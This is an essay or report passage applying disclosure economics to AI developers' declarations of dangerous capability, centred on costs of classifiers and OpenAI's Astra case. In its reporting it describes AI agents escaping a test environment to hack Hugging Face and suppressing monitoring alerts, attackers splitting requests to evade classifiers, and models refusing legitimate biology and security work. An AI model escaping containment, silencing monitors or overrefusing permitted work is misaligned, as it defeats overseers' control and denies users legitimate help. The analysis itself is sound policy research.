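All of these results assume that observers reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News*, tested this assumption with 324 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired participants anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the other participant, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everyone knew the rules, including that the sender always knew the number.

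If unravelling were complete, senders would report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender reports nothing. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s.

Senders were right to hide a 2, because receivers' average guess after silence was about 2.2 or 2.3 in the two versions of the experiment that gave them no feedback. These guesses were too high. Receivers knew that senders hid bad numbers, but they underestimated how often senders reported middling ones. In one version, they thought senders had reported about 28% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 43%. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had a 2 or a 3.

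Jin and colleagues raised the payoffs tenfold for an extra round, but receivers' percentage losses stayed about the same. Showing participants how often senders had reported each number did not significantly change their guesses either. In a third version, where participants learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9 across all rounds, and receivers were hardly overestimating by the last 15 rounds.

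Most people watching AI developers are in a position closer to that of the participants who got no feedback. They rarely find out what a silent developer's model could have done, and when they do, it may be a year later, as with Meta's biology scores for Llama 4. Government testers and large investors may be more sceptical than the participants, most of whom were undergraduates. But the experiment was also much easier than the real problem, because the receivers knew that the sender had the answer, whereas people watching AI developers must first work out whether a test took place.

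In the example where every developer has tested and publishing is free, observers who drew no inference from silence would assume that a silent developer's danger is 0.5. Half of the developers would then stay silent, instead of none. The participants in the experiment did draw some inference from silence, so the share of silent developers would probably be smaller than half.

### The incentive not to test

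Even if a rule makes developers publish whatever they know, a developer can comply by knowing very little. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared voluntary and compulsory disclosure when people can choose whether to acquire the information.

Suppose that developers must publish any result they have, but may decide whether to test. Observers then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they assume the average danger, 0.5. A developer that tests must publish a result between 0 and 1, but before it sees that result, it expects a penalty of 0.5, the same as for staying silent. Testing gains it nothing on average, so any cost of testing, however small, is a reason not to test. Georgiadis derives the same conclusion for a product that is either good or bad in *Module 13*, a set of teaching notes on information disclosure.

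This changes when developers can stay silent, because being able to hide a bad result is part of their reason to test. In the earlier case, where half of the developers have tested and the cut-off is 0.59, an untested developer faces a penalty of 0.59. A tested one has a 59% chance of a result it wants to publish, with an average penalty of 0.29, and a 41% chance of a worse result, which it hides at a penalty of 0.59. Its expected penalty is 0.41, so a test is worth running if it costs less than about 0.17.

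Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that compulsory disclosure is better for society when sellers hold the information. He distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. In the example above, a test provides only foreknowledge. It changes which developers bear the penalty, but the average penalty stays at 0.5 and the models are as dangerous as before.

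Real capability tests can do more, because a developer that finds a danger can add safeguards, as xAI did with its filters after seeing Grok 4's biology scores. A seller normally has a reason to pay for such information because customers pay more for a better product, but an AI developer cannot charge the strangers its filters protect. Shavell's case for compulsory disclosure is therefore weaker here, unless a law also requires the tests.

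Polinsky and Shavell studied the same trade-off for products that may injure their buyers. In their analysis, a firm that must disclose its test results still gains from testing, because it can adjust its price to the result, but it gains less than a firm that may stay silent. They found that either rule could be better for society, because compulsory disclosure reveals more of what firms know but leads fewer firms to test. When they add precautions to the analysis, firms must choose them before learning how much harm the product could do. The main benefit of testing an AI model before release is that the developer can choose precautions based on the result, so for AI their analysis probably understates the harm from discouraging tests.

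The incentive to avoid testing is stronger for a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous. Suppose it privately expects a result of 0.8. Under compulsory disclosure, it expects a penalty of 0.8 if it tests but only 0.5 if it does not. Compulsory disclosure therefore discourages testing most among the developers with the most reason to test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better.

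Observers may treat a developer's decision not to test as a bad sign. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if firms have different expectations about their own products, buyers should infer that a firm that chose not to investigate has a worse product than average. Failing to run a cheap, standard test would then look suspicious in itself. Skipping an expensive trial would be weaker evidence, because a developer with a safe model might skip it too.

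Whether a developer tests also depends on how many others have tested. In the example with voluntary disclosure, a test is worth about 0.13 to a developer when almost nobody else has tested and nearly 0.5 when almost everyone has, because observers become more suspicious of silence as testing spreads. If the test costs 0.3, a developer would skip it in the first situation and run it in the second. Testing can therefore sustain itself once it is common, but it may be hard to start.

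### How AI differs from the products in the theory

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, buyers penalise a dangerous product because it may injure them. They buy it only if it is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it. A company that uses an AI model to summarise contracts has no such reason to care whether the model could also help someone make a virus, because its share of that risk is about the same whether or not it buys the model. Most of the penalty for a dangerous model must therefore come from others, such as governments, investors or the developer's own staff.

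A weaker penalty would matter little if disclosure were free, but it makes the cost of proof much more important. Suppose a developer's penalty is only a quarter of the danger observers attribute to its model, and proof still costs 0.1. The cut-off then drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Four in five developers stay silent, and their models' danger averages 0.6, only slightly above the average for all developers. If the penalty is less than a fifth of the believed danger, nobody publishes. Observers then learn nothing from silence, even if every developer has tested its model and every observer reasons perfectly.

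Grossman argues that sellers can also prove quality that buyers cannot check by offering a warranty that pays out if the product fails. Buyers conclude that a seller who refuses full cover has something to hide. An AI developer could in principle promise to compensate the victims of a weapon built with its model. But the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and investigators might never establish which model the attacker used. A refusal would therefore reveal little, because a developer with a fairly safe model might refuse as well.

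AI also differs because a finding of danger can also attract customers. A model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work may be useful to drug companies, and one that finds serious software flaws may be useful to security teams. If this benefit outweighs the penalty, the theory's prediction is reversed, because developers with the most capable models want to publish and silence suggests a weak model. With half of the developers tested, observers should then infer a danger of 0.41 from silence, instead of 0.59. To tell which figure is closer to the truth, they would need to know whether declarations help or hurt a developer's business.

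Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all published findings that the simple theory predicts they would hide, but that does not settle whether they were advertising, because they may have had other reasons. Smith notes that company managers also disclose bad news more often than the standard theories can explain, and suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for openness. AI developers have another reason to disclose, because they have published safety policies and would look bad if they ignored them.

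Such obligations also change what an observer can infer from silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that companies publish less good news when they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. If a developer would face serious consequences for concealing a crossed threshold, its silence is some evidence that its tests found nothing alarming, but silence from a developer with no thresholds and no duty to report is not.

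## Whether declaring costs a developer business

A declaration can cost a developer money in two ways. The developer has to pay for safeguards, which use computing power, delay releases and block some customers' legitimate work. The announcement itself may also lose it money, if customers, investors or governments treat the developer worse for admitting that its model may be dangerous.

A developer can run safeguards without announcing that its model has reached a threshold. xAI filtered questions about biological weapons without declaring that Grok 4 had reached one, and Google kept its weapons protections on Gemini 3 Pro after finding that the model was below one. Declaring therefore burdens a developer only with what it could have avoided by staying silent. For a company that would have run the same filters anyway, that is only the effect of the announcement, while a company that would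 have run none also takes on the burden of the safeguards.

### What classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published two sets of figures for the classifiers it uses against weapons requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) came out three months before Claude Opus 4. By then Anthropic had already improved on an early prototype, which had withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs much less computing.

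| | First published version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless queries wrongly refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |

Anthropic measured the two refusal figures slightly differently. The first is an increase over an unguarded model, and the second is the rate during a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first system checked users' questions and the model's answers separately, and attackers got past it by breaking a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic then built a classifier that checks both sides of an exchange together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a lighter first check, which reuses signals the model already produces while writing. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones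 to the classifier. A false alarm at the first check leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the customer need not notice it.

If a developer spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar its customers pay, the first version would add about 9.5 cents to that, which is enough to affect prices. The later version would add less than half a cent, which hardly matters. The company that declared first bore more of the research cost, and later developers can start from the cheaper version whether or not they declare anything, because Anthropic has published how it works.

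Classifiers are only part of the ASL-3 protections. Explaining the policy it rewrote in February, Anthropic (2026) described the full set of protections as feasible for one company to adopt alone at "reasonable costs", but gave no figure. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar protections, so it has an interest in making this claim.

Anthropic was less confident about higher levels of capability. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can yet fully secure a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave the expected cost of later safeguards as one reason for the change. Its evidence therefore gives only weak support to the second premise, that declaring is costly, for the threshold it has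 dealt with, and stronger support for the thresholds above it.

### Blocked scientists and vetted access

An average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group of customers. If a model wrongly refuses 0.05% of a million harmless queries, it refuses 500. If 10,000 of those queries concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, biologists lose 5% of their requests. At the older rate of 0.38%, they would lose 38%. Real refusals are probably less concentrated, but a virologist can still face a refusal rate far above the average.

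Meta's testers had to leave Claude Opus 4.6 out of their biology comparison because it refused too many questions. The questions resembled ones an attacker might ask, so Anthropic may have wanted its model to refuse them. xAI complains more broadly that excessive refusals slow doctors and disease-monitoring programmes. Both companies compete with Anthropic, and neither has shown how many scientists switched to another model.

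Security researchers have a similar difficulty, because defence and attack often begin with the same work. A researcher who finds a flaw may need to demonstrate an attack before the software's maintainers accept that it is serious. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of OpenAI's Astra refuses to write such demonstrations. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

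Developers try to win these customers back through vetted access. They check who an organisation is and what it does, then give it a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this for cybersecurity, and Google gives trusted testers early access to some models. But the checks take staff time, and a small firm or an independent researcher may not pass them or bother to apply. Customers who miss out can turn to open-weight models, which require no vetting.

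### How OpenAI declared Astra

The Astra declaration is the most expensive on public record, and OpenAI has described much of what it involved. The case is hard to interpret because it came soon after a separate incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. By 25 July, safety experts were telling Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might already have passed its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI has consistently said that Astra took no part in the attack.

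On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day. It had also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

How much a declaration harms a developer's business depends heavily on the level declared. A Critical finding can delay research as well as sales, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

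OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum.

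OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the deciding tests, experts had watched the model find previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

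OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. A wider group was to follow through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

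OpenAI had warned ordinary customers that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT, or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, might have to review an action before the model continued. If a company had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop instead, which is worse for a business running automated jobs overnight than for someone at a screen. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

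Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both statements can be true, because a model may accept a harmless request that a separate monitor later stops.

### What the declaration added to Astra's costs

Some of these burdens would have existed without the declaration, because OpenAI was tightening security after the Hugging Face attack anyway.

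| Burden | Cause, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Mainly the Hugging Face attack |
| Pause in Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The finding of 7 August |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | Both |
| Monitoring of all other internal uses of Astra with tools | The finding of 7 August |
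| Restricted access to advanced cybersecurity functions | Astra's cyber capability |

The costs of declaring cannot be completely separated from the costs of the attack. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. A developer that had suffered the attack but said nothing about Astra would still have faced some of the costs.

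The length of the delay is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. The finding delayed the first release by 27 days if OpenAI had been ready to launch on 7 August, and by less if it had planned a later launch. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year that autumn, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, 27 days of sales are worth about $3.7 billion. But OpenAI went on selling its other models, so it lost only the extra sales that Astra would have brought. If Astra would have raised sales by 5%, the delay cost about $185 million in sales. The 5% is an assumption, and some customers may only have postponed buying.

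Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covered, with large differences between types of work. If that work made up half of OpenAI's computing, the overall increase would be 10%. At launch OpenAI extended the monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gave no figure. The 20% estimate is well above the 1% for Anthropic's later classifiers, which fits Anthropic's expectation that safeguards become more expensive at higher levels.

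OpenAI does not appear to have raised prices to cover the monitoring costs. A spokesperson said it would not pass them directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Willison (2026) quotes the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding tests at maximum effort. If computing costs rose and prices did not, OpenAI's margin fell, unless Astra was cheaper to run in other ways.

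Some customers were annoyed. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that paying subscribers had expected access at launch, and that within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for what he called a messy rollout. He did not attribute the wait to the safety finding in his apology as quoted there, and developers also stagger launches when they are short of computing capacity.

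OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't include how many subscribers cancelled, how many tasks the monitors interrupted by mistake, or how many security teams chose another provider. So there is evidence of delay and extra computing, but no measured loss of users or sales. The closest measure is OpenAI's revenue, which The Wall Street Journal reported was roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November. OpenAI disputes the impression of stagnation and says its revenue is growing rapidly.

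Even if revenue was flat, the declaration may have had little to do with it. At launch, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's accounts would look the same whether customers chose Anthropic for its higher score or were put off by the word "Critical".

### Lawsuits and investigations

The clearest penalties so far have come from governments, for incidents rather than declarations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It wants the court to order the company to change its practices, make it give up the profits from those practices, and impose $2,500 for each violation by each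 of the two OpenAI entities it sued, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The fines depend on how a court counts violations. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation. Court orders on how OpenAI trains its models could matter more than a fine of either size.

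This case offers evidence that candour can both hurt and help a developer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes how the state used OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If OpenAI had published nothing, the state would have had less to quote. But California also accuses OpenAI of publishing too little. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. Fuller disclosure would have helped OpenAI on this charge.

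Disclosure alone cannot explain the suit either, because Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, but California's suit names only OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It sent the requests after officials found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to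 3% of yearly sales, or about $1.5 billion for a company selling $50 billion a year. But it may not have the power to act here, because the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

Reporting an incident is a different kind of admission from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. An incident has already happened, usually to somebody who can complain about it. Hugging Face could have gone public whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet and would have been damaged if it came out anyway. A declaration concerns what a model could do, normally before anyone has been harmed, and often only the developer has the evidence. The developer can also cite the safeguards that accompany a declaration as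 proof of care. Astra led to a declaration although there had been no incident, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were not declared Critical.

Observers do not always distinguish declared danger from actual harm. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an automatically written entry about Astra's release in an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although the release itself had harmed nobody.

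A declaration could still create legal risk later. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a developer declares that a model can hack well-protected systems and the model then does so, a prosecutor could quote the declaration to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that had never tested the model could plead ignorance, though a court might regard the failure to test as negligence. Published safety promises carry a similar risk, since California argues that OpenAI's were deceptive, and a developer that promised less would have fewer promises to break. Legal protection for developers that report honestly could reduce this disadvantage.

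### What declaring can earn

Business customers may trust a developer more if it looks for danger and reports what it finds. This is plausible when the safeguards also protect the customer. Astra's monitors, for example, are meant to stop the model from exceeding its instructions, which is useful to a company that gives an AI agent access to its files. The same company gains little from a biology classifier, so a declaration about hacking may recover more of its cost through sales than one about weapons.

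Direct evidence of such trust is scarce. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, contains about 94 pages of risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that this section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic evidently thought it could describe these dangers and still sell its shares. But companies also list risks to prevent investors from complaining later that they weren't warned, so the section's length is poor evidence that investors like candour.

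Anthropic does warn investors in its prospectus that a dispute with the US government could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A safety policy can therefore put business at risk, but this one restricted what customers could do with the models and had nothing to do with reaching a capability threshold.

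Declaring can also help a developer shape the rules. A company that already pays for safeguards gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and it has supported four California bills, including one on AI-enabled biological threats. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones and informed laws in California, New York and the EU.

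The declarations seem to have had less influence than the policies. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that "cannot rule out" makes a weak case for demanding anything from others, because the developer is admitting that it does not know. Politicians have responded faster to incidents. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed breaches in the summer of 2026, members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

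### The charge that danger claims are marketing

Critics suspect that developers call their models dangerous to advertise them, and some circumstantial evidence supports this. OpenAI announced its first High rating for biology on the day it launched ChatGPT agent. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) describes the product as an attempt to cash in on demand for AI agents. When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", meaning an age of AI with broadly human-level ability. Astra had not beaten its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, but it was the first model at the Critical level, which gave OpenAI a way to set it apart.

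The charge can mean that a developer exaggerates the danger, or that it reports a real danger and benefits from the publicity. Of these, only exaggeration would make declarations worthless as information. Publicity for a true finding would weaken the second premise by giving developers a reason to be honest.

The evidence suggests that the hacking danger is real. CPO Magazine said the run of breach disclosures in 2026 almost looked like a marketing campaign, but added that independent British testing had since confirmed that the models tend to "go rogue" when developers reduce their guardrails. Hugging Face also confirmed the attack on its own systems. These checks concern incidents and earlier models, so they do not verify that Astra reached the Critical level.

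OpenAI's conduct is also some evidence that its warning wasn't purely marketing. It delayed research and withheld the functions that security companies would presumably have paid most for. If it had only wanted attention, it could have issued the warning without these measures. But OpenAI needed much of the extra security after the Hugging Face attack anyway, and scarce access can make a product more attractive. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published what the delay cost.

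Far more businesses need to find software flaws than need help in a virology laboratory. Declarations about hacking capabilities therefore have the most advertising value and deserve the closest scrutiny for exaggeration.

### Revenue and the use of Chinese models

A developer can declare that it has crossed a threshold and still grow quickly. Anthropic made the first declaration and has kept its ASL-3 protections ever since. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

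This comparison does not show that declaring cost Anthropic no business. Both quarters came after the declaration in May 2025, so there is no earlier baseline. Demand for AI also grew quickly over the same year, and Anthropic released much better models. Without the declaration, its revenue might have grown elevenfold or thirteenfold. Most customers would also never notice a biology classifier, since a company that uses Claude to write software seldom asks about viruses.

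US companies have adopted Chinese models whose developers have declared nothing. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). This supports the third premise, that developers lose little by staying silent. These companies apparently did not treat the lack of a declaration as a reason to stay away, although the theory of unravelling predicts that they would.

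But the companies had other reasons for their choice. According to the same report, Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. A business can download them, run them on its own computers and adapt them, which it cannot do with Claude. It might make the same choice even if the Chinese developer had published a frank declaration. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, which would be a real penalty. But they object to Chinese technology as a security risk, not to missing capability findings, so an American developer that stayed silent would escape the penalty.

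Comparing sales at Anthropic and the Chinese developers does little to show whether declaring costs a developer business, because they differ in price, quality, nationality and access to the weights as well as in what they declare. Sales can rise for both whether a declaration costs Anthropic a lot of business, a little or none.

### Evidence that would isolate the effect

Anthropic probably already has the data for a better test. It launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but only Opus 4 came with a declaration and the ASL-3 protections. This difference should have affected biologists more than other customers. Suppose that, over the following months, the retention rate for Opus 4 was 6 percentage points lower than for Sonnet 4 among biologists, but only 2 points lower among other customers. The 2 points would reflect differences such as price, and the remaining 4 would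 be a reasonable estimate of how much the declaration and its safeguards reduced retention among biologists. The estimate would be wrong if biologists disliked Opus 4 for some other reason.

To measure the effect of the safeguards alone, a developer could randomly assign customers to stricter or looser classifier settings for borderline harmless requests and compare how many renew. It would have to keep the block on clearly dangerous requests the same for everyone. OpenAI could provide similar evidence from Astra by publishing how many legitimate tasks its monitors stopped and whether the affected customers came back.

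To measure the effect of the announcement alone, researchers need a case in which the wording changed and the safeguards did not. Google withdrew its stated doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in November 2025, which comes close if the model's protections stayed in place. If business use then rose, that would suggest the stated doubt had put customers off, though Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in the same month, which would make the result hard to interpret. Researchers could also ask corporate buyers to choose between hypothetical AI suppliers with the same price, performance and restrictions, and tell a random half of the buyers that one supplier had made a declaration. That would isolate the announcement's effect, although people answering a survey may not choose as they would with their company's money.

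Researchers may eventually also be able to use share prices to test whether declaring loses a developer business. Google's parent company and Meta are already listed, but they earn so much from advertising that a finding about one model would barely move their share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on their models, and both are heading for stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Once their shares trade, researchers could compare a developer's share price on the day of a declaration with those of similar companies. The declaration would have to be separate from any product launch, as OpenAI's announcement of 7 August 2026 was, coming nearly four weeks before Astra's release.

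## How one developer's declaration affects its rivals' decisions

The fourth premise is that when one developer declares, this gives its rivals an incentive to conclude that their own models have not reached their thresholds. A game between two developers makes this easier to check. Each has a model that may have reached a threshold, and each decides whether to declare that it has. The numbers represent how well each developer does, in arbitrary units.

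| | B declares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A declares | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A stays silent | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B declares, A gets 3 by declaring too and 4 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 1 by declaring and 2 by staying silent. Silence is better for A by 1 either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both declared.

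A simpler rule produces the same numbers. Both companies start at 2, and each declaration takes 1 from the company that makes it and gives 2 to the other. The declaring company loses 1 on balance because it spends computing power on classifiers and monitors, launches later, and loses customers whose work its model refuses, though it may gain some trust or publicity. The rival picks up some of those customers. It also benefits from better safeguards on a dangerous model, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for every company.

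The real values are uncertain. Anthropic's later classifiers add only about 1% to computing, so the burden of declaring a weapons threshold may now be close to zero for a company that would have run them anyway. For OpenAI's Astra, the burden included weeks of delayed research. The benefit to the rival is harder to estimate and could be less than 1. In that case, two silent companies would do better than two honest ones, and they would have no shared interest in an agreement, although the public would still have an interest in one.

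Declaring becomes the better choice if it adds more than 1 to a developer's payoff, or if silence subtracts more than 1. If customers reward a declaration with an extra 1.5, then by declaring, A gets 4.5 rather than 4 when B declares, and 2.5 rather than 2 when B doesn't. Smaller effects can combine to give the same result, such as a reward of 0.6 for declaring and a penalty of 0.6 for silence.

But this game does not quite support the fourth premise. B gains 1 from silence whether or not A has declared, so A's declaration doesn't change B's decision. It would matter only if it changed B's gain from silence, which it could either raise or lower. Suppose observers become suspicious of a silent company once its rival has declared, and this lowers the silent company's payoff by 1.5. B then gets 2.5 from silence and 3 from declaring, so if A declares, B does too. If neither has declared, going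 first is still a loss. Suppose instead that customers rush to the only product without restrictions, so that a lone silent company gets 5. A's declaration then doubles B's gain from silence, from 1 to 2.

### How a declaration could give rivals an excuse

A committee that would rather not declare still needs a reason it can write down, and what other companies have done may supply one.

A precautionary declaration can look like a false alarm if a year passes without strong evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that more than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He expected that a company slowing down alone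 on such evidence would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

A year without a visible attack is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 2% chance of contributing to a visible attack within a year. After a year without one, the observer should still think there is a 49.5% chance that the model is dangerous. The safeguards that come with a declaration make the evidence even weaker, because they are meant to prevent such an attack. But a rival's committee under pressure to launch may not do this calculation, and the journalists who would criticise its decision may not either.

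A company can also set a threshold too high for its models to reach. Anthropic's policy used to have a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Reaching it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the 2026 rewrite removed this threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Nothing suggests that a rival's declaration prompted the change, but it shows how much freedom each company has to set its own thresholds. Two months later, Meta moved in the opposite direction and made its weapons threshold easier to meet.

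Low marginal risk, which xAI cited for Grok 4.20, offers another excuse. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. This can justify weaker safeguards, but not the lack of a finding that a model crossed a threshold, because OpenAI measures capability against the tools of 2021. A company that hasn't defined a capability level, such as xAI, doesn't separate the capability finding from the decision about safeguards.

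The excuse that a new model adds little risk comes more from rivals' silence than from their declarations. A declared model with strong safeguards gives attackers little that is new, so it hardly lowers the marginal risk of the next model. An equally capable open-weight model lowers that risk a great deal, whether or not anyone has declared the open-weight model dangerous.

### OpenAI's clause for unguarded rivals

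OpenAI wrote a competitor clause into its framework in April 2025, before any developer had made a declaration. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
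- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers. Fortune (2025) reported that critics disliked the clause, among other things in the new framework.

The clause changes only what OpenAI does after a finding. The thresholds stay the same, so a model that has reached High is still High even if many rivals have released similar models. In terms of the game, invoking the clause would make declaring less burdensome for OpenAI without increasing the benefit of staying silent.

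How strict the conditions are depends on the other developer. Staying more protective than Anthropic is demanding. But if the other model has open weights, its users can remove its safeguards, so almost any protection at OpenAI would meet that condition. The main constraint is then the condition on overall risk. It is strict if OpenAI's model is much more capable than the open one, because weaker safeguards would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get from the open model. It becomes weak once the two models are about equal, and open-weight models tend to catch up within four to eight months.

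The biggest practical obstacle may be that OpenAI would have to confirm that another company's model had crossed one of OpenAI's own thresholds. The developers most likely to trigger the clause publish no findings about thresholds. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 came close to a model that Meta had declared on Meta's biology tests, but close scores do not rigorously confirm that it crossed a threshold. In the government tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. A developer that publishes no threshold findings therefore makes the clause harder to use, a protection OpenAI may not have intended.

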